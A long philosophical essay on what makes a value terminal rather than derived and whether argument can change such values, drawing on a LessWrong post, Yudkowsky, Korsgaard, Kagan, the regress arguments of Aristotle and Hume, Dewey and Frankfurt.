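# Terminal and derived values: what makes a value terminal, and whether argument can change it

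## The question and the words it is asked in

A terminal value is something a person values at least partly for itself. A derived value is something they value only because of how it relates to other things they care about. Most people want money for what it buys and would lose interest in a currency that no shop accepted, so money is a derived value for them. But most people value friendship at least partly for itself. Friends are often useful, but someone who wanted them only for their uses would hardly count as wanting friends. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who drew it at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and later writers have also used the terms ends and means, intrinsic and extrinsic, and final and instrumental. The word "terminal" refers to the end of a chain of explanation: if someone explains why they want a thing, then why they want whatever they gave as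 the reason, and so on, the explanations stop at a terminal value.

Some people use "terminal" in a stronger sense, to mean that argument cannot change the value. Its holder simply has it, as a system of geometry has its axioms, and argument cannot give it to anyone who lacks it. It is not obvious that every value that is terminal in the ordinary sense is also terminal in this stronger one. If so, argument can change people's minds about means but never about what they most basically care about.

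### A value that gave way

In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, described a change of mind that seems to test whether argument can change a terminal value. Two years earlier, freedom from authority had felt like a terminal value to the author, who thought authoritarians were simply wrong because of some neurological fault that reasoning could not fix. After much reading and thinking, and an attempt to run a local meetup, the author could even see some beauty in submitting to a strong leader, and believed that reasoning had caused the change. The post opened by discussing the habit of saying "my utility function", as if a single mathematical ranking captured everything a person wants. Its larger point was that moral philosophy is still unsolved and that people are less wise about it than they think. The problem raised by the example of freedom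 does not depend on the mathematics.

The post distinguishes two senses of "terminal value". In the standard sense, a value is terminal if it does not derive from anything else; the author's example is caring about beautiful things for their own sake. In the axiom sense, a terminal value is simply given, so neither argument nor evidence bears on it, and there is no point in trying to reconcile it with the values of people who do not share it. People use the axiom sense when they attribute a failure to agree to "terminal value differences". The author considers this a perfectly reasonable explanation, provided that the values really are terminal in that sense.

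Freedom from authority had seemed to fit both senses. If it was terminal, then argument had changed a terminal value, and the author no longer knew what the term was supposed to mean. If it had never been terminal, then the author had been wrong about the moral feeling that seemed most fundamental, and had little reason to trust the same feeling about any other value. The author wondered whether they had terminal values in any coherent sense.

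Both halves of the dilemma need an extra assumption. A terminal value changing in response to argument is puzzling only if argument by nature can't change such values, meaning that the axiom sense of "terminal" follows from the standard one. Without that assumption, the author may have cared about freedom for its own sake in 2011 and stopped by 2013, just as people sometimes love a place for its own sake and later don't. Losing one supposedly terminal value threatens the others only if the main evidence for all of them was that they felt fundamental.

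The author had an independent reason to distrust that feeling. People asked what they believe most confidently tend to name something that sets them apart from an opposing camp, such as the existence or non-existence of God, although they are surely more confident that the sky is blue. People asked for their terminal values similarly tend to pass over beauty and friendship and name whatever their side is currently fighting about. This is an observation from experience, not a finding, but it is easy to recognise.

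The case may also fall between the two options. In the discussion under the post, the author explained that freedom still mattered, in what still felt like a fundamental way, and that hierarchy and social order now mattered too. The author no longer felt disgust at authority or a sense that freedom was sacred, and no longer believed that these were terminal values. So the author may have kept the value itself and only stopped ranking it as highly and calling it terminal. That makes the case a less clear example of a lost terminal value than it first appears, and it is in any event one person's recollection. It also shows that "I was argued out of it" can describe many different changes.

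### Asking why

LessWrong's usage comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which begins with someone who wants chocolate. The supermarket has chocolate, the person has to drive to get there, and the car door needs a key, so the person pockets the car keys. If asked why they want the keys, the person would cite each of these steps in turn until they reached the chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person immediately stops wanting to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, but still wants chocolate and orders a chocolate pizza.

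The keys, the car and the drive had instrumental value for this person, meaning that the person valued them as causes of something else. Instrumental value is the most common kind of derived value. It is less clear whether the person wanted the chocolate for its own sake. Most people would say they want chocolate because they enjoy it, and have no further answer if asked what they want enjoyment for.

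English does little to distinguish terminal values from derived ones. Yudkowsky points out that someone whose sister is dangerously ill will say they "want" to save her life and "want" to give her penicillin, even though they would fight to keep the penicillin from her if it were going to kill her.

A terminal value can also be useful for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well. He wants this for the child's sake, and no doubt also because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. The child's welfare is then both a terminal and an instrumental value for him, which is why the definition includes the words "at least partly for itself". People probably value many other things, such as health, in both ways.

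A terminal value can be outweighed, and the other misunderstanding is to suppose that it must win every conflict. Yudkowsky imagines that saving his sister with penicillin would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the penicillin, and weep, but it would be odd to conclude that he had only wanted her to live because he believed the Earth would survive it. Her life mattered to him for itself, and something else mattered more. The point applies to the LessWrong author too. A person who comes to accept a leader's decisions may have discovered that freedom was only a means to something, or may still value freedom for itself but be trading it for the good of getting things done, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

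### What a person values and what is good

The same kind of "why?" question can be asked about goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone asking whether it is good to help others in time of need. If the answer is yes, because it is good that their needs be satisfied, the person can ask what is good about that. One might reply that it just is good, or that it brings people pleasure, and then the same question can be asked about pleasure.

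This chain about helping others resembles the one about the chocolate, but it concerns what is good, regardless of who wants it. The chocolate chain describes a person, and a psychologist could in principle check it. Philosophers say that a thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and a person can terminally value something that lacks final value. A miser who loves gold coins for themselves, and would love them even on a desert island, values them terminally, but hardly anyone would infer that a heap of coins there is a good thing.

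How far what a person values can differ from what is good depends on one's theory of what it is to be good. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. On this account, the miser is mistaken because he values what we would not value under those conditions. Whether someone is mistaken then depends largely on what makes conditions ideal and who "we" are, and Lewis lists both among the questions his definition raises.

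"Intrinsic value" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two senses. Many philosophers have used it for anything good for its own sake, and the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal value" as another name for it. But the philosopher G. E. Moore also held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, on what it is like in itself. It is clearer to keep "intrinsic value" for this narrower sense, "final value" for being good for its own sake whatever the source, and "terminal value" for what a person values for its own sake.

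Psychologists use "terminal" differently. In Milton Rokeach's survey, described in the encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research*, people rank eighteen "terminal values" and eighteen "instrumental values" by importance. Terminal values are desired end states, such as freedom, equality, peace or salvation, and instrumental values are modes of conduct, such as politeness, honesty or obedience. Freedom therefore counts as terminal even for people who want it only because free countries are richer, and honesty counts as instrumental even for people who would not lie to save their own lives. The rankings may show how much people care about freedom, but they cannot show whether it is a terminal value for anyone in the standard sense.

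### Wanting something and believing it good

Even within one person, "valuing" covers at least two states, desire and evaluative belief (the belief that something is good). In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea. She tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that it seems like a good idea. The most widely held theory identifies her desire with the first of these, the disposition to act. On another view, which may go back to Socrates, wanting something is the same as believing it is good. If so, convincing Nora that tea is bad in every respect would itself remove her desire for it.

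Ordinary experience suggests otherwise. In *Desiring, Valuing and Believing Good*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) discusses a person who wants a cupcake but does not think it would be good to eat it. He doubts that this is a standard case of wanting. On his view, desiring a thing, valuing it and believing it valuable involve nearly the same dispositions, and it seems to him about as accurate to say that the person really wants to leave the cupcake alone as to say that they want to eat it. He may be right about what is typical, but the atypical cases are the ones that matter when someone is trying to change another person's values, because an argument may change the belief and leave the desire as it was. A recruit can become sincerely convinced that armies need obedience and still bristle at every order. The LessWrong author's case is interesting partly because the author reported a change in both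 the belief that freedom was a terminal value and the disgust at authority.

### What counts as argument

Arguing with someone here means offering considerations that they accept as relevant. A person has been argued out of a value when they give it up because of such considerations. These may be facts, principles, comparisons with other cases or remarks about where the value came from, and they need not make a good argument.

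Many things other than argument change people's values. Threats can make a person act differently, and in time perhaps feel differently, without giving them any reason to think they were wrong. A drug can have the same effect overnight. Habituation works more slowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which it produces new terminal values from early childhood. On this theory, an infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, learns to associate both with its mother's presence, which regularly comes before them, and so comes to want her presence for its own sake, without being given a reason to. Mixed cases are common. A convert, for example, may have heard a good argument from someone whose approval they badly wanted.

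Under this definition, argument can change a derived value by changing a belief that the value depends on. The news about the earthquake was an argument against driving to the supermarket, and it worked at once because wanting to go there depended on a belief about where the chocolate was. If a person wants something for its own sake, it is hard to say what anyone could tell them that would count against wanting it.

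Deciding whether there are moral facts would not settle whether argument can change a terminal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts, while error theorists accept that they do but hold that none of them is true. A realist can believe that some people are unresponsive to the moral facts, and a non-cognitivist can believe that attitudes shift when people think things over. Some realists trace most moral disputes to disagreements about non-moral facts among people who share their fundamental principles, while others accept that some disputes are fundamental.

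The LessWrong author's puzzle mixes three questions. The first is whether the word "terminal" means only that a value does not derive from other values, or also that argument cannot change it. The second is whether argument can in fact change the values that people hold for their own sake. The third is whether a strong moral feeling is good evidence that a value is terminal.

The freedom case cannot settle these questions by itself, because the answer to one changes what the case implies about another. If terminal values are immune to argument, and argument really did remove the author's attachment to freedom, then the attachment was never terminal and the feeling that it was terminal was mistaken. If terminal values are not immune, the feeling may have been accurate, and the author may have given up a terminal value because of an argument. The little evidence the case provides about the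 reliability of such feelings fits Yudkowsky's remark that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" do not feel different as moral beliefs, although for most people who hold both, the first surely depends on the second.

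## The ways a value can be derived, and what is left when none applies

Yudkowsky's chocolate buyer valued the car keys because they would help bring about something else. Derived values are so often of this kind that many philosophers write as if there were no other. Michael Zimmerman and Ben Bradley call this a mistake in the 2025 revision of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value. One thing can matter to a person because of another without helping to cause it. People looking for their own terminal values can easily miss this. They ask what further result they want, find none, and conclude that the value is terminal, even though it depends on something else in another way.

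### Causes, parts, signs and cases

Most people who take medicine value it only because they believe it will protect or restore their health. Preventing something counts as causing here, so a person can value an aspirin for stopping a headache before it starts, even if it produces nothing he enjoys. Many causes have both good and bad effects, and philosophers disagree about whether to call them instrumentally good, instrumentally bad or both. A patient's attitudes are easier to describe. He can want an antibiotic because it will cure his infection and dread it because it will make him sick, and both attitudes derive from how he feels about the effects.

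Someone who loves a symphony may find its slow movement dull on its own and care about it only for what it adds to the whole. The movement is part of the symphony, not a cause of it, so a listener who hears it is already getting some of what she wants, whereas a patient who swallows a pill is not yet any healthier. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he considered the awareness of a beautiful object very valuable, but saw little or no value in the awareness or the object taken separately.

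A whole can also derive its value from its parts. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, may value a holiday just for the pleasures it contains. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) reports that Moore would have called such a whole good for the sake of the pleasure in it and not for its own sake. Others count it as good for its own sake despite the derivation. Moore's usage suits terminal values better, because the hedonist would happily exchange the holiday for any other that contained as much pleasure.

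A good test result pleases a patient because it is a sign that she is healthy, though it does nothing to make her healthy. Someone who wants an effect has a reason to produce its cause, but the patient's wish to be healthy gives her no similar reason to produce the signs of health. If she bribed the laboratory to print a better result, she would get nothing she wanted.

A value can also derive from a general principle that applies to a particular case. A man who believes in keeping promises wants to return his neighbour's ladder on Saturday because he said he would. Returning the ladder is itself keeping the promise, rather than a step towards keeping it later. If someone asked what he hoped to gain, he might say that he wanted nothing further and was doing it because it was right. That makes the wish sound terminal, but he does not value returning the ladder on Saturday apart from the promise.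 Many moral opinions about particular laws and policies probably derive from principles in this way.

Value can be derived in other ways too. A woman who lends her house to a struggling artist for a year gives him the chance to create masterpieces, and she may be glad she did even if he wastes it. People may value a painting because looking at it is worthwhile. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2015), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value*, warns that defining extrinsic value as whatever is not intrinsic groups together very different kinds of value.

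Argument can remove any of these derived values, just as news of the earthquake removed the wish to drive to the supermarket. The medicine may turn out to be useless. A scholar may show that another composer added the slow movement, the laboratory may admit it mixed up the samples, or the neighbour may say he never wanted the ladder back.

Some definitions of "terminal" miss this. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a page on Arbital, a reference wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, defines a preference as terminal if it does not come from looking at further consequences. By that definition, the patient's pleasure in her test result is terminal, since she is not looking to anything the result will bring about. The definition is good enough to separate the chocolate from the car keys, but it is too broad for deciding whether argument can change terminal values. The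 answer would be an easy yes, because a phone call from the laboratory would be enough to change one.

People can explain why they value something without naming another value. A woman may say she loves the sea because it is vast and never still. She is describing the sea, not something else she wants that it provides. Similarly, if pleasure is good for its own sake, it is still good because of some feature, presumably that it is pleasant. A terminal value can therefore have an explanation, so long as the explanation does not consist entirely of the person's other values.

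### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that being valuable in itself is different from being valuable for its own sake. The distinction between final and instrumental value concerns how we value a thing, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns where the value comes from, either the thing itself or some other source. The familiar contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value takes one term from each pair.

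People who merge the two distinctions will infer that anything that gets its value from something else is only a means. Korsgaard objected to the view that if something is good because it is pleasant, it must be a mere means to pleasure. A cellist may love playing because it is pleasant and still love the playing itself, rather than a feeling she would be just as happy to get from a pill.

Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it kept them warmer. They may list the coat among the things they have always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. But if human beings did not feel the cold, nobody would have wanted coats. Korsgaard concluded that people can value such a thing partly for its own sake, on condition that it is useful.

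She also thought that ends get their value from the interest people take in them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this confuses two meanings of "source". In their comparison, the conventions of chess make a move's legality depend on the position on the board, but a player who explains why the move is legal points to the position. In the same way, a person's desires may give an object its value, while the person values the object for its own features. The comparison also helps answer a common suspicion about terminal values, that people who pursue what they want really only want to satisfy their desires. Someone's desire for freedom may be the reason that freedom matters to her, but it doesn't follow that she values freedom as a way of satisfying a desire.

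### The pen and the dress

If Korsgaard is right that the two distinctions are separate, some things may have final value that is not intrinsic. *Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen stopped being useful long ago, but Kagan suggested that one could still reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. An identical pen would have all the same intrinsic properties, but no museum would want it. The value of Lincoln's pen as an end, if it has any, therefore depends on its history, and specifically on its having been a means to a great good. Kagan concluded that we should be open to the possibility that a thing's value as an end sometimes depends on its value as a means.

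Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They accept that her admirers' wish to feel connected with her may help to cause their attachment to the dress, but they deny that the admirers value it merely as a means to that feeling. They compare the dress to a wilderness that people value because no human being has touched it, and would go on valuing even if they could never visit it.

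*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, a 2009 philosophy blog post, describes mementos as connecting us to someone we care about, where we value the connection in its own right. The post separates this from the question of whether the memento is itself of ultimate concern or adds value to something larger. An old letter from a friend, for example, might matter non-instrumentally and still matter for the friend's sake.

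Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, takes this point much further and denies that any of the three objects has final value. According to Kagan, the pen has final value because it had instrumental value. Tucker replies that things have instrumental value because of the value of what they bring about. The pen's value therefore comes from the value of something else, so it isn't final value on the usual accounts. Diana's dress doesn't have final value either, he argues, because it would not have had the same value if she had been a villain. Tucker thinks these objects have sentimental value instead, which is the capacity to stir the feelings of particular people. He also accuses the other philosophers of moving too quickly from what people value to what is valuable.

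That last complaint does not affect terminal values, because they depend on what people value, and Tucker himself accepts that an admirer may value the dress as more than a means. His main argument does apply to them. If an admirer treasures the dress because she admires Diana, the dress may be a derived value for her, even though it is not an instrumental one. But this "because" does not settle whether the value is derived. Two people may be friends because they both love chess, and it would be wrong to infer that each values the other for the sake of chess. To show that the dress is a derived value, one has to show that in caring about it the admirer is only caring about Diana. It is not enough to show that her admiration for Diana helps explain why she cares about the dress.

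### Objects and facts

Someone who holds that final value is always intrinsic could also reply that the fact that Diana's dress exists has final value, rather than the dress itself. Diana's ownership is external to the dress, since it concerns how the dress relates to someone else, but it is internal to the fact. The fact would then have its value in itself, and the dress would have only derived value, as the object the fact is about. W. D. Ross, who thought that only facts can be good for their own sake, would have treated Korsgaard's enamelled frying pans the same way.

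This makes values easier to add up, because they all belong to one kind of thing. It also fits people's preferences, which seem to be about states of affairs: someone who prefers an apple to an orange usually prefers having or eating the apple. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this view puts "the cart before the horse". If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is surely because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right fact. Admirers might value the dress's existence, or its continued existence now that it exists, or they might only think it would be bad for someone to destroy it deliberately. Preferring is also only one way of valuing. People cherish dresses, protect forests and respect other people, and they direct these attitudes at things and persons.

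The dispute affects what argument can do to a terminal value. Suppose an admirer values the dress for its own sake, but loses interest in it when an expert proves to her that it is a copy. If she valued that particular dress, evidence has removed a terminal value. If she valued the existence of Diana's own dress, her terminal value is unchanged, and she has only learned that she does not own that dress. Her reaction might favour one description. If the genuine dress turned up and she immediately felt the same about it, it would be natural to say that she had cared all along about whichever dress was Diana's. If she grieved for the copy she had kept for twenty years, she was more plausibly attached to that object.

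In the 2025 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Zimmerman and Bradley write that there is still considerable debate about whether facts, rather than objects, have intrinsic value. They mention a compromise in which objects such as frying pans can have a kind of intrinsic value, but a different kind from that of happiness or knowledge. They keep the traditional term "intrinsic value" for what is good for its own sake, but say this does not commit them to the view that such value depends only on intrinsic properties.

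### What "terminal" does not mean

Health, like the welfare of one's child, can be both a terminal and an instrumental value. People want to be healthy so that they can work, travel and play with their grandchildren. Many also think being healthy is good in itself. A man who learned that his liver was diseased, but that the disease would never hurt him, limit him or shorten his life, might still mind. If so, health is a terminal value for him, though most of his day-to-day concern for it may come from what it lets him do.

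A terminal value can be very weak. Arbital's two main examples are enjoying chocolate, which is terminal, and getting into a car in order to drive somewhere, which is derived. If a mother is eating chocolate when her son has an accident and needs to go to hospital, she will want to get into the car far more than she has ever wanted chocolate, even though getting into the car matters to her only as a means. The strength of that want comes from her concern for her son. A derived value can even be stronger than any one of the values it serves, as when someone wants money for a dozen purposes, none of which would be worth much trouble alone.

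Adding the strength of the derived values to the strength of the values they serve would still be a mistake. If the doctor arrived at the house, the mother would lose nothing by not driving to the hospital. Arbital similarly notes that adding up all the instrumental values along a chain may count the same value several times.

A terminal value may lose every conflict with certain other terminal values. Ross thought pleasure and virtue were both good, but he appears to have believed that any amount of virtue was better than any amount of pleasure. On that view, pleasure would still be good for its own sake. A person could likewise value both for their own sake and always choose virtue when they conflict.

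A person can also have more than one terminal value. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that might be good for their own sake includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, peace, adventure, good reputation and freedom. A hedonist would keep only pleasure. The meaning of "terminal" doesn't settle whether the hedonist is right, and most philosophers who have written about what is good for its own sake have not been hedonists.

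A terminal value can also be conditional. Most people would stop caring for a friend who turned out to be cruel, but they do not value their friends as a means to kindness. Korsgaard's coat is another example, if she is right that people value it for itself only while coats are useful. The person need not value the condition itself. A man may love a song only when he is sad, without wanting to be sad. This makes terminal values harder to recognise, because someone who would stop wanting a thing if circumstances changed may hold either a derived value or a conditional terminal one.

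### The standard sense defined

The phrase "not only because of something else they value" has to exclude the keys and include health. Tucker points out that "only" can keep such a phrase from excluding anything. Nobody values a knife only because of the value of what it cuts, since its shape and the laws of nature also help explain its value. The solution is to count only the other things a person values, not facts like these. The blade's shape explains how wanting to cut rope leads someone to want the knife, but it doesn't give her a second thing to care about. If she wants the knife only for cutting rope, its value to her is wholly derived.

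The definition must also concern what a person cares about now, not how they came to care about it. It should allow objects, people and activities, as well as facts, to be terminal values, so that it does not depend on how philosophers settle the case of the dress. A father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake has a terminal value, whether we call that value the child or the child's welfare, because wanting the child to do well is a large part of caring about the child.

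In the standard sense, a person's valuing of X is *derived* to the extent that they value X for the sake of something else they value, Y, because they believe X is a cause, part, sign or case of Y, or is related to it in some other way. X is a *terminal value* for a person at a given time if and only if they value X at that time and their valuing of X is not wholly derived.

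## Whether every chain of reasons must end in a terminal value

This definition doesn't guarantee that anyone has a terminal value. People might value everything for the sake of something else, so that the explanations never stop. The usual reply is the regress argument, an old argument that the explanations have to stop somewhere.

Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". For example, bridle-makers serve riders, riders serve the general, and the general wants victory. If nobody wanted victory, there would be no point in making the bridles.

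In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Or he may say that he needs his health to do his job, wants the job for the money, and wants the money for the pleasure it buys. Hume thought it absurd to ask why he wants pleasure, because it is impossible that "one thing can always be a reason, why another is desired".

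With its steps written out, the argument is this:

1. A person values something, such as exercise.
2. Either exercise is a terminal value for him, or he values it wholly for the sake of something else he values.
3. The same is true of that other thing, and of whatever he values it for.
4. The series cannot go on for ever.
5. The series cannot return to something already in it.
6. So the person has at least one terminal value.

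Aristotle and Hume both defend the claim that the series cannot go on for ever. Neither passage mentions the possibility of a circle.

### One ending or many

If the argument works, every chain of derived values ends in some terminal value, but it doesn't follow that they all end in the same one. Every letter in a postbag has an address, but the addresses can differ. "Every chain has an end" (∀c∃e) is a weaker claim than "one end is shared by every chain" (∃e∀c), and inferring the second from the first is a fallacy.

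G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), thought that Aristotle appeared to commit the fallacy of inferring that all chains of reasons end in the same place because each must end somewhere. Aristotle can be read more charitably. He says that *if* there is an end for the sake of which we desire everything else, it must be the chief good, and he uses the regress only to show that we don't choose everything for the sake of something else. A few pages later he allows that there may be more than one end. Hume's examples don't require a single end either. One of his chains stops at pain and the other at pleasure, and he adds that virtue is also desirable on its own account.

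Aristotle believed that happiness is the only thing people never choose for the sake of something else. But he held that they would choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues even if nothing resulted from them. These are therefore terminal values in the standard sense, but people also want them for the sake of happiness, so a chain of reasons can reach one terminal value and continue to another.

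The argument also doesn't show where any particular person's chains end. It implies only that there is a terminal value somewhere. The man in Hume's example works for money, but many doctors and teachers would say that they care about the work itself, and some people who say this are probably mistaken. Even someone who can't think of a further reason may have overlooked one.

Hume goes too far in saying that the man can give no reason for hating pain. The man could describe what pain is like, as the woman who loves the sea can describe the sea. That would give a reason for his hatred without adding a further value to the chain.

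### Could a chain go on for ever?

People have finite minds, so nobody has an endless list of separate values, but a simple rule can generate an endless series. A businessman might want this year's profit only to invest it and make a larger profit next year, and give the same kind of reason for wanting any later year's profit. Most people like this presumably also enjoy doing business, or the status it brings, and their chains of reasons end there. The difficult case is a businessman who gets nothing from profit except the means to make more.

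In *Intrinsic Value* (1965), Monroe Beardsley compared the regress argument to the argument that there must have been a first cause because causes cannot go back for ever. He was writing about what is good, but his objection also applies to what people value. Something is instrumentally valuable if it leads to something else of value, which need not be valuable in itself. So someone can say that all value is instrumental without contradiction. Gilbert Harman (1967) likewise found no inconsistency in an endless series of things, each desirable only because the next one is.

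Hume's view that every chain of reasons must end is difficult to reconcile with an argument in his own *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. A character there objects to the argument for a first cause that anyone who has explained each of twenty particles has explained all twenty. By the same reasoning, if each of the businessman's wants is explained by the next, nothing remains to be explained.

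Beardsley also denied that people must know what is good in itself to know what is useful. They can see that healthy people get on with whatever they are doing, and that illness creates problems and makes them harder to solve. He concluded that all value is extrinsic, and that the concept of intrinsic value has no application, since we could never know that anything had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this conclusion goes too far, because something might have intrinsic value even if we could not know whether anything does.

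A defender of the regress argument can grant that an endless series is consistent but object that it doesn't determine how much anything in it matters. Let V(1) be how much the businessman cares about this year's profit, V(2) how much he cares about next year's, and so on. If he cares about each profit only as a sure means to the next, then V(1) = V(2) = V(3), without end. These equations hold whether every V is 10, zero, or minus 10, so the series cannot explain why he wants profits rather than being indifferent to them or dreading them. Paul Taylor, who also thought a world without intrinsic value was possible, described its inhabitants as practical people who know how to get things done but have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

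If the businessman really cares, something must account for the 10. Beardsley's supporters could say that it is habit, and for some people that is probably true. But if habit keeps a concern going and none of the person's other values explains it, the concern is very hard to distinguish from a terminal value. Hume's objection about the particles leaves out the fact that we can explain each want only by assuming that the next one is already there.

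Beardsley's opponents do have to give up the common view that useful things must get their value from something good. Conee points out in *Instrumental value without intrinsic value?* that something can be useful just by preventing something bad. The Dutch boy who plugged the dike did something useful even if nothing good ever came of it, because he prevented a catastrophe. Hume's first chain of reasons also ends in an aversion, the hatred of pain. In principle, all of a person's terminal values could be aversions.

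### Circles and networks

People can drift into a circle of reasons through muddled thinking, but the circle gives them no reason to want anything in it. Suppose a man keeps his job only to pay for his car, and keeps the car only to get to his job. If he lost both on the same day, he would have no use for either. If someone pointed this out, he would probably either give another reason for working or start looking for a way out.

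Some chains of reasons look circular but are really long sequences. A person eats to work and works to eat, but Monday's dinner gives them strength for Tuesday's work, which pays for Tuesday's dinner. The sequence ends when the person dies. If the last dinner is worth eating, it must be for some reason other than the next day's work. If it isn't worth eating, then there was no point in the work that paid for it, or in the dinner before that, and so on back to the beginning.

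A more attractive proposal is that a person's values support one another in a network. A woman's friendships keep her healthy, her health lets her play in an orchestra, and the orchestra gives her and her friends something to do together. If someone asks why she values any one of these, she can point to the others, and it seems arbitrary to pick one as the foundation. Some philosophers think beliefs are justified in the same way, by how well they fit together, without any of them being basic.

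This describes many people's lives well, but those lives still contain terminal values. The entries in a crossword also support one another, but interlocking words that answer none of the clues are not a solution. If the woman cared about each thing in the network only for what it did for the others, losing all of them at once would be no worse for her than losing the job and the car was for the man. She would surely mind a great deal, so either she values some of these things partly for themselves, or she values the whole life that they make up. In the second case, the things may be derived values, as parts of that whole, but the whole is a terminal value.

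The network may still describe how people justify their values, or how they revise values that conflict. The regress argument concerns what people value things for, so a terminal value may have plenty of support from a person's other values.

### Dewey and the roast pig

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey objects that the regress argument wrongly treats ends as fixed before anyone thinks about means, so that only the means are left to choose. Dewey thought that people form and revise their aims while dealing with particular difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* uses the example of a newborn baby to show how aims begin. The baby at first cries from hunger, with no purpose, and starts to cry in order to be fed only after noticing that crying brings food.

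Adults keep learning from consequences in the same way. Dewey's example is a physician, who forms his idea of what health would be for his patients by finding out what is wrong with them and what can be done about it, rather than deducing the treatment from an absolute idea of health. Once a patient recovers, her health becomes a means to other things. Dewey called this the continuum of ends and means. Whatever someone achieves becomes a condition of what happens next, and has to be judged as one.

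To show what is wrong with judging ends apart from means, Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic essay about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people find that they like the taste of the burnt pigs. From then on, whenever they want pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey argued that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, this would not be absurd, since the villagers got the pork they wanted. The method looks absurd only when one weighs the pork against the burned houses and considers other ways of getting it.

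A defender of the regress argument can agree that the villagers are foolish to burn down a house for a dinner. It is foolish because people want shelter and don't want to spend months rebuilding. If houses sprang up overnight and nobody needed them, the method would be odd but not foolish. Judging an end by its means is therefore a matter of weighing it against other things people care about, and the regress argument applies to those things too. The story is a good reason not to pursue any end regardless of the consequences, but it doesn't show that the villagers enjoyed the pork for the sake of something else.

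Dewey accepted that people enjoy things for themselves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that every school subject, arithmetic as much as poetry, should at some time be a good "to be appreciated on its own account". He thought pupils who had never enjoyed a subject this way would also get less use out of it later. He opposed a permanent list of ends that experience could not revise, and the regress argument doesn't provide one. It shows at most that a person has some terminal value now, which may be a different one next year. It is harder to say whether learning what they must give up for an end changes how much people value it or only whether they pursue it. The villagers, for example, might stop burning houses but still like pork as much as before.

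### Ends that it is useful to have

Dewey's remark about arithmetic suggests that it can be useful to value something for its own sake. Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), arguing that someone who cared about nothing for its own sake would have no reason to do one thing rather than another and would find no activity worthwhile. Means get their value from ends, but ends are also valuable because they give people something to do. On Frankfurt's view, a person deciding what to care about should therefore consider what it would be like to spend a life pursuing it. An end that anyone could achieve at once by pressing a button might be excellent, but it would give people very little to do.

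In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz used the term "maieutic ends", from the Greek word for midwifery, for goals that people achieve by acquiring other goals. Settling on a career is an example, because it requires acquiring the goals of a particular career. A student who wants something to live for might consider several professions, choose medicine, and in time care about curing her patients for its own sake.

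Medicine need not be a derived value for her just because she chose it in order to have something to live for. Her reason for coming to value it can differ from what she values it for now. At twenty she might have swapped medicine for any profession that promised to be as absorbing. If she would still do so at forty, medicine is only a means for her. But if she would refuse because she cares about her patients, she values their recovery for itself, however calculating her original choice was.

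The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment that separates the two more sharply. An evil demon wants you to value him for his own sake, and threatens you with severe suffering unless you do. You have a strong reason to value him, though he is plainly not good. If you merely served him out of fear, his favour would be a derived value and he would not be satisfied. Suppose instead that you took a drug that made you adore him. Your adoration would be terminal even though you took the drug only to avoid the suffering, and it would protect you only because it was terminal.

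The student is in a similar but better position. Medicine gives her something to live for only if she cares about it as more than a means to that end. She cannot make herself care in this way just by deciding to. She can enrol, work on the wards and see whether she comes to care, though some people who do this never come to care.

Her devotion to medicine might even depend on the direction it gives her life, so that she would gradually lose interest if it stopped providing any. Medicine would then be a conditional terminal value for her, like Korsgaard's coat, rather than a mere means.

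The regress argument also applies to the student's original wish for something to live for. She may have wanted it because she was bored, or because she wanted her life to contain something that mattered to her. Either way, that chain of reasons has its own ending, which may have nothing to do with medicine.

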